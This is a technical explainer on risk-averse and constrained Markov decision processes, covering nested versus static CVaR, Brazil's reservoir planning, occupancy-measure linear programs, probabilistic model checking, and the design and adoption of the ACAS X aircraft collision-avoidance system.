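In a finite MDP, two of the coherence properties are enough to plan backwards from the last step. The first, monotonicity, is that a return at least as high as another in every case is valued at least as highly. The second is that a guaranteed bonus raises the value by the amount of the bonus. Monotonicity makes working backwards safe because a better plan from some next state can't lower the value of any earlier state. The best action therefore depends only on the state and the time step, even if the agent could use the whole history.

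Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, proved this for continuous states and actions too, under additional continuity and boundedness conditions. They also covered runs with no fixed end, where each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$ if rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. This is because if two guesses for $V$ differ by at most 5 in every state, the discounted values differ by at most $5\gamma$, and the two properties prevent $\rho$ from enlarging the difference. The best policy is then stationary. Unlike the discounted static ERM, a nested measure applies the same level of caution at every step.

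This result does not require a coherent measure, so it covers VaR. However, Bäuerle and Glauner found that nested VaR can make the best policy myopic in models where values rise or fall steadily with the state. Their general theorem for unbounded rewards does require coherence. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes* (Shen, Stannat and Obermayer, 2011) also allowed unbounded costs and treated average risk over an infinite horizon as well as discounted risk.

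Policy iteration takes more work than in the risk-neutral case, because evaluating a fixed policy requires solving nonlinear equations. They are nonlinear because the values being solved for determine which next states are the worst. Ruszczyński solved them with a version of Newton's method.

In *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012) derived similar equations for undiscounted runs that eventually stop, and applied them to optimal stopping and organ transplants. They showed that a randomised policy can be strictly better than any deterministic one under some risk measures. With CVaR, randomising can't help if the tail includes the randomness of the action, because the CVaR of a mixture is never above the highest CVaR among its parts.

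### Why nesting restores consistency

Suppose two plans earn the same rewards up to step 5, and from then on the first plan's value is at least as high as the second's in every case. A time-consistent measure must then rank the first plan at least as high at the start. Nested measures meet this condition because their one-step measures are monotonic, which preserves the ranking at each step back to the start. An agent that solves the problem again at step 5 with the same one-step measure has no reason to change its plan.

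Conversely, Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* that a time-consistent measure must have the nested form if it is monotone, gives zero rewards a value of zero and lets the planner take the current reward outside the measure. Under these conditions, a planner who insists on time consistency can choose only the measure to use at each step.

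Static measures have a different advantage, law invariance, which means that their value depends only on the distribution of the return. In *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) asked which measures are both law-invariant and time-consistent. They assumed monotonicity and the certain-bonus rule, and required that any possible loss, however unlikely, have a negative value. Under these assumptions, only the ERM has both properties, with the mean and the worst case as its limits. Their theorem also permits negative $\beta$, which describes a risk-seeking planner. The only coherent members of the family are the mean and the worst case.

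The proof starts with a tiny fair bet that wins or loses $\varepsilon$. The measure assigns this bet a value, and adding the right constant to the payoff makes that value zero. An agent can repeat the adjusted bet many times and stop by any rule with a time limit, and time consistency implies that the total is still worth zero. With suitable stopping rules, these repeated bets can approximate any bounded distribution of returns, so the value of one tiny bet determines the value of every such distribution. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the only free parameter left is $\beta$.

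More measures are possible without the certain-bonus rule. Kupper and Schachermayer show that, under mild continuity conditions, any law-invariant and time-consistent measure then equals the certain amount with the same expected utility as the return, for some increasing utility function. With most such functions, the agent has to remember the reward it has earned so far.

Another option is to weaken the consistency requirement. Kupper and Schachermayer cite a result by Weber, who required only that a planner who is certain to accept a position tomorrow also accepts it today, and likewise for rejection. This leads to shortfall risk measures, which set a limit on the average of some penalty for losses and do not include CVaR.

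### Two systems with the same returns

Nested CVaR is time-consistent, so by the theorem it can't be law-invariant. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of a failure that costs 100, and the failure comes without warning. The worst 10% of outcomes include all the failures, so their average, the 10% CVaR, is −10.

In another version, a warning light comes on in 10% of runs, and a tenth of those runs end in failure. Nobody can act on the light, and the distribution of the return is the same as before. But once the light is on, the 10% CVaR is −100, and because the light comes on in exactly 10% of runs, the nested value at the start is also −100. The light therefore makes the nested value ten times worse. The ERM is the same in both versions.

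The length of a time step matters for a similar reason. Suppose the yearly return is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is the sum of independent, identically distributed returns from each step. With one yearly step, the 10% CVaR is −1.75. With monthly steps the nested value is −6.1, and with daily steps it is −33.5, although the distribution of the yearly return is the same. A modeller who shortens the time step and keeps $\alpha$ fixed therefore unintentionally makes the planner more cautious.

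### How caution compounds

Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, each with a 5% chance of losing 1. The mean return is −1. The static 10% CVaR is about −2.9, the average return over the worst 10% of runs. The nested measure applies the 10% CVaR at each step. The loss makes up half of the worst 10% of a step's outcomes, so each step is worth −0.5 and the 20 steps total −10. The probability that a run loses 10 or more is about one in 88 million.

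With 100 steps, the static CVaR is about −9.1 and the nested value is −50. In the static case, losses average out over a run, so the tail moves closer to the mean in relative terms. The nested value is calculated as if every step had a bad outcome, so losses can't average out.

Under the static measure at 10%, the adversary behind CVaR can multiply the probability of a run by at most 10. Under the nested measure, it can multiply the probability of each step by up to 10, so the product over 20 steps can reach $10^{20}$. The nested value at level $\alpha$ over $T$ steps is therefore never below the static CVaR at level $\alpha^T$, but this guarantee is too weak to be of much use when $T$ is 20.

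A planner can choose a milder level for each step. In the example with 20 steps, a one-step $\alpha$ of 34% gives the static value of −2.9. With 100 steps, the matching level is 55%. The matching level depends on the length of the run and the distribution of the rewards, so no fixed rule converts "the worst 10% of runs" into a one-step level.

### The two-step gamble again

Nested CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR. In the two-step gamble at $\alpha=60\%$, the best static plan takes the safe option after a first reward of 10. The nested planner gambles whatever the first reward was, because the gamble on its own has a CVaR of 0.67.

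| Plan for step two | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Never gamble | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Gamble only after 0 | 3.33 | 2.22 |
| Gamble only after 10 | 0.67 | 1.78 |
| Always gamble | 2.33 | 2.33 |

Each nested value is the 60% CVaR of two totals, each consisting of a possible first reward plus the value of step two after that reward. For example, if the agent gambles only after a first reward of 10, the totals are 0 and 10.67, and the CVaR is $(0.5\times0+0.1\times10.67)/0.6=1.78$.

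For this plan the nested value is higher than the static one. Of the runs that earned 10, only the fifth that went on to lose the gamble are among the worst 60% of all runs. The static adversary can concentrate on those losses, but the nested adversary can raise their probability in step two only from 20% to 33%.

Changing the one-step $\alpha$ doesn't close the gap in static CVaR between always gambling and the best plan, because the best plan's choice in step two depends on the first reward. A nested planner makes the same choice whatever the first reward was, unless its options tie.

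### What the nested value means

*Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making* (Delage, 2025) lists difficulty of interpretation as the drawback of nested measures, and critics consider it serious. According to *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, Gupta and Shao, 2024), critics argue that nested measures are hard to elicit from a decision-maker, hard to justify, and different from what people understand by the risk of a sequence of decisions. For example, a hospital manager can say how bad the worst 5% of treatments may be, but would find it much harder to say what the CVaR of next week's CVaR should be. Haskell and colleagues also cite work showing that nesting can be overly conservative.

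Bäuerle and Glauner show that if the one-step measure is coherent, the nested value equals the lowest expected total return over a set of models. An opponent observes the state and action at each step and picks the worst distribution that the measure allows. This result is a good answer to the claim that the nested value means nothing for the whole run. In certain models where values rise or fall steadily with the state, the nested objective is also a coherent, though nonstandard, measure of the total return if each step uses a weighted average of CVaRs.

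This gives the number an exact meaning, but an engineer still has to judge whether the opponent is plausible. With a 10% CVaR at every step, the opponent can multiply the probability of a bad transition by up to ten each time. An engineer who has estimated a failure rate from years of records is unlikely to accept that the estimate could be that wrong. A milder measure, based on how wrong each probability could be, is easier to defend.

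Critics can also question how much consistency matters. An agent can keep to the best static plan by tracking the remaining distance. Haskell and colleagues call such plans pre-committed, because the agent may not deviate from them once it has started. A robot that finishes its task in ten minutes can easily follow such a plan. This is much harder for an organisation that updates its forecasts every month and whose managers change, so the nested measure has a real advantage there.

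A planner can compute nested policies for several one-step risk levels, simulate each policy, and choose the one whose simulated returns have the best static CVaR. This keeps the fast recursion and lets the planner report the static CVaR, which is easy to interpret, instead of the nested value. The chosen policy may still have a worse static CVaR than the optimal policy, as it does in the two-step gamble.

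Haskell and colleagues propose a more general framework in which the user states targets for a stream of payoffs and the planner minimises the premium needed to meet them. Nested measures, expected utility and static CVaR are special cases. They note that there is no established way to choose among these objectives.

### Estimating the one-step risk from samples

When the planner has a simulator instead of a table of probabilities, it has to estimate $\rho$ from sampled next states. A small sample makes CVaR look too good on average. With one sampled next state, for instance, the estimate is that state's value, so on average it equals the mean. This error enters the recursion at every step.

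One remedy is to treat the threshold $z$ as part of the action. For a fixed $z$, CVaR's formula is an ordinary average, so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate. Delage uses expectiles. An expectile minimises an average squared error that weights errors on one side more heavily than on the other, so the planner can learn the one-step risk by regression.

Ruszczyński and Zhang instead change the risk measure to suit the sampling. Their simplest version draws $N$ next states, takes the worst value among them, and defines the risk as the average of this worst value over many repetitions. With $N=2$, the 5% chance of loss in the example above counts as 9.75%, so 20 steps are worth −1.95, compared with −10 under nested 10% CVaR.

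They prove a bound on the total loss from learning in problems too large for a table, but it contains the factor $N^{H-1}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. For $N=2$ and 20 steps, the factor is 524,288. The actual loss may be smaller than the bound, but the bound guarantees little for long runs.

### Planning for reservoirs

Hydropower supplies more than half of Brazil's electricity, and the country's planners have used a nested risk measure in their official model since 2013. Reservoir water is free, but using it now may force the operator to burn expensive fuel or cut supply in a later drought. So each month's decision depends on the value of stored water in all later months.

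A table over reservoir levels quickly becomes too large. Four reservoirs with 100 levels each have 100 million combinations, before the planner adds recent inflows to the state. Stochastic dual dynamic programming, which Pereira and Pinto published in 1991, avoids the table when costs and constraints are linear. The value of stored water is then a concave function of the reservoir levels, so each additional unit is worth no more than the one before. A tangent to such a function never lies below it, so the lowest of several tangents gives an upper bound on the value. Planners call these tangents cuts.

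Each iteration has two passes:

- In the forward pass, the planner simulates sequences of inflows from the first month to the last. Each month it solves a linear program for the best releases, using the current cuts as the value of the water left over, and records the reservoir levels reached.
- In the backward pass, it returns from the last month to the first. At each recorded level it solves the next month's linear program for every possible inflow. Each solution gives a value and a slope, the gain from one more unit of stored water. The planner averages these values and slopes to form a new cut for the month before.

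To add caution, the planner changes only the weights in this average. A common one-step measure puts weight $1-\lambda$ on the mean and $\lambda$ on CVaR. If the worst share $\alpha$ consists of whole outcomes, the planner multiplies their probabilities by $1-\lambda+\lambda/\alpha$ and all others by $1-\lambda$. The resulting cut is valid at all reservoir levels, even where different outcomes are the worst, because the measure is the lowest mean over a set of reweightings and any one of them gives an upper bound.

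A small example shows both passes. The operator has 6 units of water, and using a unit now saves fuel worth 1. Next month is dry with probability 20%. In a dry month the system is 6 units short, and each unit it can't draw from storage costs 4.5. In a wet month there is no shortage. The one-step measure has $\lambda=25\%$ and $\alpha=50\%$.

At first the planner has no information about the future except that its cost can't be negative, so the forward pass stores nothing. In the backward pass, the dry month has a value of −27 and a slope of 4.5, while both are 0 for the wet month. The dry month belongs to the worst half, so its weight rises from 20% to $0.2\times1.25=25\%$. With $y$ units stored, the new cut is

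$$V\le 0.25\,(-27+4.5y)=-6.75+1.125y.$$

Each stored unit now gains 1.125 and costs 1, so the next forward pass stores all 6 units and the reservoir ends the first month full. A risk-neutral planner would compute a gain of only 0.9 and leave the reservoir empty. Storing the water raises the average cost from 5.4 to 6 but lowers the cost of a dry month from 27 to 6.

The method needs inflow shocks that are independent from month to month. Dry months tend to follow dry months, so planners usually add recent inflows to the state, predict each new inflow from them, and treat only the prediction error as the shock.

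Nesting also makes it harder to decide when to stop. The cuts give an upper bound on the best value. In the risk-neutral case, the average return of simulated runs estimates the current policy's value, so the planner can stop when this estimate is close to the bound. Averaging simulated runs doesn't estimate a nested value, because every month of every run needs its own set of alternative futures. With 20 possible inflows per month, one year has about $4\times10^{15}$ branches. Planners can instead stop after a fixed number of iterations or when the upper bound has almost stopped falling.

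### Brazil's risk parameters

Before 2013, Brazil's official model minimised the average cost, but the operator ran extra fuel-burning plants when reservoirs were low. The model's water values were therefore based on a policy that the operator did not follow. In March 2013, the National Energy Policy Council ordered planners to build risk aversion into the model itself. That September, they adopted the mixture of mean and CVaR, with 25% of the weight on the worst half of outcomes.

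The authorities have changed the parameters several times. The table lists four of the settings. For each one, it gives the factor that multiplies the probability of an outcome in the tail, and the resulting total probability of the tail.

| In force from | Worst share α | Weight λ on CVaR | Factor in the tail | Reweighted probability of the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 50% | 25% | 1.25 | 62.5% |
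| 2017 | 50% | 40% | 1.40 | 70% |
| 2023 | 25% | 35% | 2.05 | 51% |
| 2025 | 15% | 40% | 3.27 | 49% |

The 2017 change increased caution about the whole worse half of outcomes, and the later changes shifted that caution towards rarer and more severe outcomes. The 2017 setting multiplied the probability of an outcome between the worst 25% and the worst 50% by 1.4, but the 2025 setting multiplied it by only 0.6.

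These factors are moderate for a single month but compound over several. If the monthly shocks are independent, six successive months in the worst 15% have a probability of about one in 88,000. Under the 2025 setting, the planner weights such a sequence as if its probability were about one in 72. A cautious operator therefore starts its fuel-burning plants earlier and keeps more water in the reservoirs, which raises the average fuel bill and makes shortages less likely. Brazil also derives its short-term electricity price from the computed value of water, so a change in $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ affects what generators earn and what buyers pay even in a year without a drought.

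## Limits on the probability and expected cost of failure

Many safety requirements are limits. An operator may have to keep failures below 1% of runs, or the average spill below a certain volume, while earning as much as possible. A constrained MDP adds costs $c(s,a)$ to the model and a limit $\kappa$ on their expected total. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that meet the limit. If a failure ends the run and $c(s,a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ causes it, the expected total cost is the probability of failure, so the same method handles both kinds of limit.

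Value iteration doesn't work here. Saldi (2018) points out in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the principle behind it does not generally hold under constraints. Whether an action in one state keeps the policy within the limit depends on how much of the limit the policy uses in other states, and that total isn't available in a backward recursion.

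### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The standard solution, which Eitan Altman set out in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, changes the unknowns. Instead of choosing an action for each state, the planner solves for $q_t(s,a)$, the probability that the run is in state $s$ at step $t$ and the agent takes action $a$ there. Together these numbers form the policy's occupancy measure. The expected return and the expected cost are both weighted sums of them, so the problem becomes a linear program:

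$$\max_{q\ge 0}\ \sum_{t,s,a} q_t(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{t,s,a} q_t(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le\kappa,$$

$$\sum_a q_0(s,a)=\mu(s),\qquad \sum_a q_{t+1}(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}p(s,a,s')\,q_t(s,a).$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the mean reward of the step and $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The last equation sets the probability of being in a state equal to the probability of arriving there. For 10 states, 3 actions and 20 steps, the program has 600 unknowns, 200 such flow equations and one limit.

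The planner recovers a policy by having the agent take action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ with probability $q_t(s,a)/\sum_b q_t(s,b)$. If a run has no fixed end, $q(s,a)$ is instead the expected discounted number of visits. The planner can ignore the history without getting a worse policy. For discounted problems, *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) cites the proof that every policy, even one that uses the whole history, has the same occupancy measure as some policy that depends only on the current state and may randomise.

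With a single limit, the agent needs to randomise in at most one state at one time step. If a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible set, where the number of positive unknowns can't exceed the number of equations and limits. Every state that the run can reach under the policy needs at least one positive unknown, and randomising in a state requires an extra one. Each limit allows at most one extra.

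### A coin toss over danger

Suppose a vehicle can take a risky route, with an average reward of 10 and a 4% chance of failure, or a safe route, with an average reward of 6 and no chance of failure. The probability of failure must not exceed 1%. If the vehicle takes the risky route with probability $x$, its average reward is $6+4x$ and its probability of failure is $0.04x$. The best choice is $x=0.25$, which gives an average reward of 7, compared with 6 for always taking the safe route. Always taking the risky route would break the limit.

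Whether such a coin toss is acceptable depends on whom the limit protects. Over 10,000 trips, the vehicles take the risky route about 2,500 times and fail about 100 times, the same as on a single route with a 1% failure rate. A regulator who counts failures across the fleet has no reason to object. But a passenger whose vehicle is assigned the risky route faces a 4% chance of failure, and after an accident the operator would have to explain that it chose the dangerous route at random while a safe one was open. The coin toss does treat passengers equally beforehand, though. If the operator always sent the same quarter of its customers by the risky route, the totals would be the same, but those customers would bear all the risk.

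The operator could send every fourth vehicle by the risky route instead of choosing at random. That is easier to audit, though the fourth vehicle still faces a 4% chance of failure. A stricter rule applies the limit at every decision, so the agent may never take an action whose chance of eventual failure exceeds 1%. This keeps each passenger's risk within the limit both before and after the random draw, and leaves only the safe route.

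The planner can also rule out randomising and look for the best deterministic policy. Suppose a middle route yields a reward of 6.8 and fails 1% of the time. A deterministic planner takes it and gets only 0.2 less than with the coin toss. Finding the best deterministic policy is much harder in a large model. Feinberg proved in 2000 that the problem is NP-hard. Planners usually add a yes-or-no variable for each state and action, which turns the linear program into a mixed-integer one.

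The best constrained policy also depends on where runs start, whereas in an ordinary MDP one policy is best from every starting state. Suppose half of all trips start from a depot with only the safe route, while the 1% limit still covers all trips. The other vehicles may now take the risky route half the time, although their own situation has not changed. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies this dependence.

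### A price instead of a limit

The planner can also assign a penalty $\lambda$ to failure and maximise the expected return minus $\lambda$ times the probability of failure. The penalty becomes part of the reward, so value iteration works again. In the example with two routes, the risky route is worth $10-0.04\lambda$ and the safe one 6. As $\lambda$ rises past 100, the planner switches from always taking the risky route to always taking the safe one, and the probability of failure drops from 4% to 0%. At exactly 100 the routes tie, so the penalty alone doesn't determine the right proportion in which to mix them.

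Prices and limits are connected through the dual of the linear program. With $X$ as the return and $C$ as the total cost,

$$\max_{\pi:\,E[C]\le\kappa}E[X]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_{\pi}\bigl(E[X]-\lambda\,(E[C]-\kappa)\bigr).$$

In the example, the minimum is at $\lambda=100$, where the right-hand side is $6+100\times0.01=7$. This $\lambda$ is also the rate at which the average return rises as the limit is relaxed, so relaxing the limit from 1% to 2% adds $100\times0.01=1$ to the average return.

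The recursion over risk levels was wrong because it exchanged a maximum with a minimum. The exchange is valid here because the return and the cost are linear in the occupancy measure, and any mixture of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure. However, policies must be allowed to randomise. If the only choices are the two routes, without randomising between them, the best permitted return is 6, but the right-hand side is still 7.

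A planner can therefore solve a constrained MDP by repeated value iteration. It raises the penalty for failure if the resulting policy fails too often and lowers it otherwise, until it has one policy on each side of the limit, and then randomises between them. No penalty leads to the middle route, because that route beats the safe one only at penalties below 80 and the risky one only above about 107. A planner that tunes the penalty without randomising will therefore miss the middle route, although it is the best deterministic choice.

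Using a penalty for failure instead of a limit on its probability also hides when no policy can meet the limit. Suppose the limit is 1%, but every policy fails at least 2% of the time. The linear program then has no solution, which shows that the limit can't be met. Value iteration with a penalty returns a policy anyway.

### Reaching a goal without entering unsafe states

Sometimes the only aim is to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states. Let $V_t(s)$ be the highest probability of doing so from state $s$ at step $t$. It is 1 in a goal state and 0 in an unsafe one. In every other state it is 0 at the final step $T$, and before that

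$$V_t(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}p(s,a,s')\,V_{t+1}(s').$$

This is value iteration with a single reward of 1 for arriving safely.

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a crash. It can also take a detour that has two stages and no risk of a crash. Each attempt at a stage takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.8. A failed attempt leaves the robot where it was.

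| Steps left at the start | Shortcut | Detour first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0 | shortcut |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.820 | shortcut |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.948 | detour |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.983 | detour |

The detour figures assume that the robot acts optimally afterwards, including switching to the shortcut if it is still at the start and short of time.

This objective counts running out of time and crashing as equally bad. With three steps left, the best policy crashes 2% of the time and runs out of time 3.2% of the time. If crashes are worse, the planner can maximise the chance of arrival under a separate limit on crashes, which is again a constrained MDP. With a crash limit of 1%, the chance of arrival falls only from 94.8% to 93.8%. The robot starts on the detour, and if its first attempt fails, it takes the shortcut with probability 3/8. After that failure, its chance of crashing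 is 5%, five times the limit. This is allowed because the limit applies to the average over all runs from the start.

### What one limit implies about another

Limits on expected cost, failure probability and CVaR can give very different results. Let $C \ge 0$ be the damage in a run. CVaR applies to $-C$, but it is easier to describe as the average damage in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. The three policies below have the same expected damage.

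| Policy | Expected damage | Probability of damage | Average damage in worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units in half of all runs | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 100 units in 1% of runs | 1 | 1% | 100 |
| 10,000 units in 0.01% of runs | 1 | 0.01% | 100 |

A limit on expected damage can't distinguish them, while a limit on the probability prefers the policy with the worst disaster. The following rules connect the three:

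- If the expected damage is at most $\kappa$, the probability of damage of $m$ or more is at most $\kappa/m$.
- If the probability of damage is at most $\delta$, the expected damage is at most $\delta$ times the greatest possible damage. Without a greatest possible damage, there is no bound.
- If the worst share $\alpha$ averages at most $\kappa$, the expected damage is also at most $\kappa$, and the probability of more than $\kappa$ is at most $\alpha$.
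- If the expected damage is at most $\alpha\kappa$, the worst share $\alpha$ averages at most $\kappa$.

The last rule becomes exact when damage is rare. If no more than a share $\alpha$ of runs suffer any damage, all of it falls in the worst share $\alpha$, whose average damage is $E[C]/\alpha$. This explains why the last two rows of the table have the same 1% tail. A CVaR limit of $d$ is then the same as an expected-cost limit of $\alpha d$, so the planner can use the linear program without tracking the damage so far. If failure is yes or no, all three limits are the same apart from scale, as long as failures are rarer than $\alpha$. CVaR adds something to the other two limits only when damage varies in size and affects more than a share $\alpha$ of runs. The planner then has to add the damage remaining before the threshold to the state and search over thresholds.

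If a run continues after a failure, a cost of 1 for each unsafe step counts every such step, so the expected cost can exceed the probability of failure. If 1% of runs flood a street and each flood lasts 20 steps, the expected cost is 0.2, although the probability is only 0.01. The expected cost is never below the probability, so limiting it also limits the probability, but the limit can be far too strict. To limit the probability itself, the planner assigns the cost only to the first unsafe step and adds a yes-or-no flag to the state to record whether that step has happened.

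### Probabilistic model checkers

PRISM, from the universities of Birmingham and Oxford, and Storm, from RWTH Aachen, are probabilistic model checkers. The user describes the system in a small modelling language and states a requirement in a formal logic, for example the highest probability of reaching the charging station without entering a flooded room. The program then works in four steps:

- It builds the MDP by listing every state that the system can reach.
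- It finds the states where the probability is exactly 0 or 1. This depends only on which transitions are possible, so it needs no arithmetic.
- It computes the probability for the remaining states, usually by value iteration.
- It reads off a policy from the actions that attain the maximum.

A policy needs memory to meet a requirement about order, such as visiting the pump room before the charging station. The program provides this by adding the stage reached so far to the state, and the rest of the method stays the same. In the last step of the method, the program must pick actions that make progress. In a state where success is certain, waiting for one step also has a value of 1, so a policy that chooses arbitrarily among tied actions could wait forever.

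Both tools can also maximise one quantity under limits on others, either by solving the linear program over occupancy measures or by running value iteration with a series of different weights on the limited quantities.

A more serious weakness of value iteration in these problems is that it can stop far from the true probability. With discounting, the size of the last change limits the remaining error, but reachability problems have no discount factor. Suppose a machine has a 1 in 10 million chance of failing in each step and the same chance of reaching the end of its service life. The true probability of failure is 50%. Value iteration starts from 0, and its first sweep raises the estimate to 1 in 10 million. A program that stops when no value changes by more than 1 in a million stops there. If it instead requires the relative change to fall below 1 in a million, it stops after about 910,000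 sweeps with a failure probability of 8.3%, and a planner with a limit of 10% would approve the machine.

Interval iteration fixes this by running a second sequence that starts from 1 and moves down. The true value always lies between the two sequences, so the program stops only when the gap is small enough. In the example, the upper value is still 91.7% when the lower one reaches 8.3%, so the program keeps running. The method is slow here, taking about 69 million sweeps to narrow the gap to one in a million.

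The upper sequence can also get stuck. If an agent may wait in a state, and its best alternative succeeds half the time, the equation for that state is $V=\max(V,\,0.5)$. Every number from 0.5 to 1 solves this equation, so a sequence that starts at 1 stays there. Haddad and Monmege, and separately Brázdil and colleagues, solved this problem in 2014. If the agent can stay forever within a group of states, their methods merge that group into a single state before iterating.

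Optimistic value iteration, which Hartmanns and Kaminski published in 2020, is usually faster. It runs the lower sequence, picks a candidate upper bound slightly above it, and checks the candidate with one more sweep. If that sweep raises no value, the candidate is a true upper bound. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues compared the main algorithms in 2023 and recommended this one as a sensible default.

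Memory usually limits the size of the model. With 100 million states, three actions per state and four possible next states per action, a model has 1.2 billion transitions. At 12 bytes each, they take up about 14 GB, so a workstation can handle models with tens of millions or low hundreds of millions of states. The second sequence adds less than 1 GB. The protocol models that Meggendorfer solved for CVaR are small by this standard, but a system of ten components with ten states each has 10 billion combinations. Decision diagrams, which store repeated structure only once, can shrink some models of this size, but they help little when every state has a different value. Continuous quantities such as position have to be put on a grid first. Saldi proved that, under continuity conditions, the best value of the gridded constrained problem approaches the true one as the grid gets finer. There are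 also separate methods for chance constraints on continuous states.

### Collision avoidance in aircraft

An MDP of this size has been used in aviation. Regulators require large airliners worldwide to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), a last defence against mid-air collisions that tells pilots to climb, descend or level off. It assumes that both aircraft will keep flying in straight lines and that the pilot will respond after five seconds, and it applies a large set of rules. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, cite simulations in which it cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots obey. But the rules are hard to change. By 2010, nobody could explain some of them, according to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*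 (2010), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

The successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table computed offline. For vertical manoeuvres, the state is the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until they are close horizontally. The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. In the model, the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay. A collision has a very large cost, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a small one. The planner works backwards from the moment of closest approach to minimise the total expected cost.

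In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) put the number of states at up to 10 million. Computing the table of expected costs took about 10 minutes on one thread of a desktop computer, and the table occupied about 300 MB. It stores the expected cost of every advisory in every state because the aircraft's exact state is never known. Once per second, the system assigns probabilities to the possible states, uses them to weight the stored costs, and picks the advisory with the lowest average. This shortcut ignores the value of gathering information because it assumes that the uncertainty will disappear after the next step.

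When the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude, the table often delays the alert, which surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. An early advisory might have to be reversed once it becomes clear which aircraft will end up higher.

ACAS X has outperformed TCAS in simulation. The standard measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near mid-air collision means two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. In the 2012 evaluation, ACAS X had 47% less collision risk and 40% fewer alerts than TCAS. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance*, reported a risk ratio of 1.48% for ACAS X, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. They also found that ACAS X's advisories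 caused half as many near-collisions. They reported 59% fewer alerts in their abstract but 50% fewer in their results.

These numbers come from the developers' own simulations and depend heavily on the set-up. The risk ratio of TCAS was 9.0% in the first evaluation and 3.6% in the second, so only comparisons within one evaluation are very informative. In its opinion on the new system, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency made the more modest claim that ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, had been shown to be equivalent to the current version of TCAS II in European airspace.

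ACAS X also did worse where its model was incomplete. In the 2012 tests, it issued 38% more advisories than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways, because the developers had not modelled aircraft that fly close together on purpose. They addressed this with a separate table for such approaches.

### Where ACAS X stands

International standards have covered ACAS Xa since November 2022. A European Union (2025) rule lets operators of large aeroplanes install either ACAS Xa or the current TCAS II, and FlightGlobal reported that the new system would not become compulsory. The FAA has approved ACAS X for aeroplanes since 2020, but The Air Current reported after the final report on the Washington collision that the agency had not yet certified a commercial product.

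That collision, between a regional jet and an army helicopter in January 2025, killed 67 people. The jet's TCAS worked as designed but did not tell the pilots to climb or descend, because it suppresses those instructions below a certain altitude, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, concluded that ACAS X could have significantly reduced the risk. The NTSB wants new aircraft to have ACAS X and existing aircraft to replace TCAS with it, according to AIN (2026). The House and the Senate passed different safety bills but had not reconciled them by their August 2026 recess. In September, the NTSB called 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, AVweb reported.

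### What the prices did

The ACAS X optimisation penalises collisions but sets no limit on them. The developers imposed limits outside the optimisation by requiring ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every measure of safety, disruption and pilot acceptance. They then adjusted the penalties over nine rounds in fifteen months to meet these requirements, much like the search over $\lambda$ but with experts reviewing the results of each round. The first three tables produced fewer alerts than TCAS, but more of the disruptive kind that order a climb or descent. The developers responded by raising the general penalty for an alert and adding a penalty for advisories that differ greatly from the aircraft's current vertical speed. Disruptive alerts ended up 28% below the TCAS level.

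Putting the limits into a linear program would have been difficult. The program would have had tens of millions of unknowns, and the resulting policy might have chosen some actions at random, which is hard to defend when two crews have seconds to react. Many of the measures were also not part of the MDP. The developers obtained them by replaying more than 100,000 recorded encounters and simulating millions more from a statistical model of US air traffic.

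Expected cost is also a reasonable measure here because the model treats a collision as a yes-or-no event, so a CVaR limit on collisions would only restate a limit on their probability. The cost assigned to a collision determines how cautious the system is. If a collision cost as much as 10,000 alerts, for example, the system would withhold any alert that lowered the chance of a collision by less than 1 in 10,000. Unnecessary alerts are also dangerous, because pilots who receive too many of them may stop trusting the system.

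Some requirements cannot be traded against other objectives. For example, two aircraft avoiding a collision must not both climb, so the first to choose sends the other a message that forbids one direction. ACAS X adds a cost to every advisory that conflicts with this message, and the cost is large enough to prohibit those advisories in effect.

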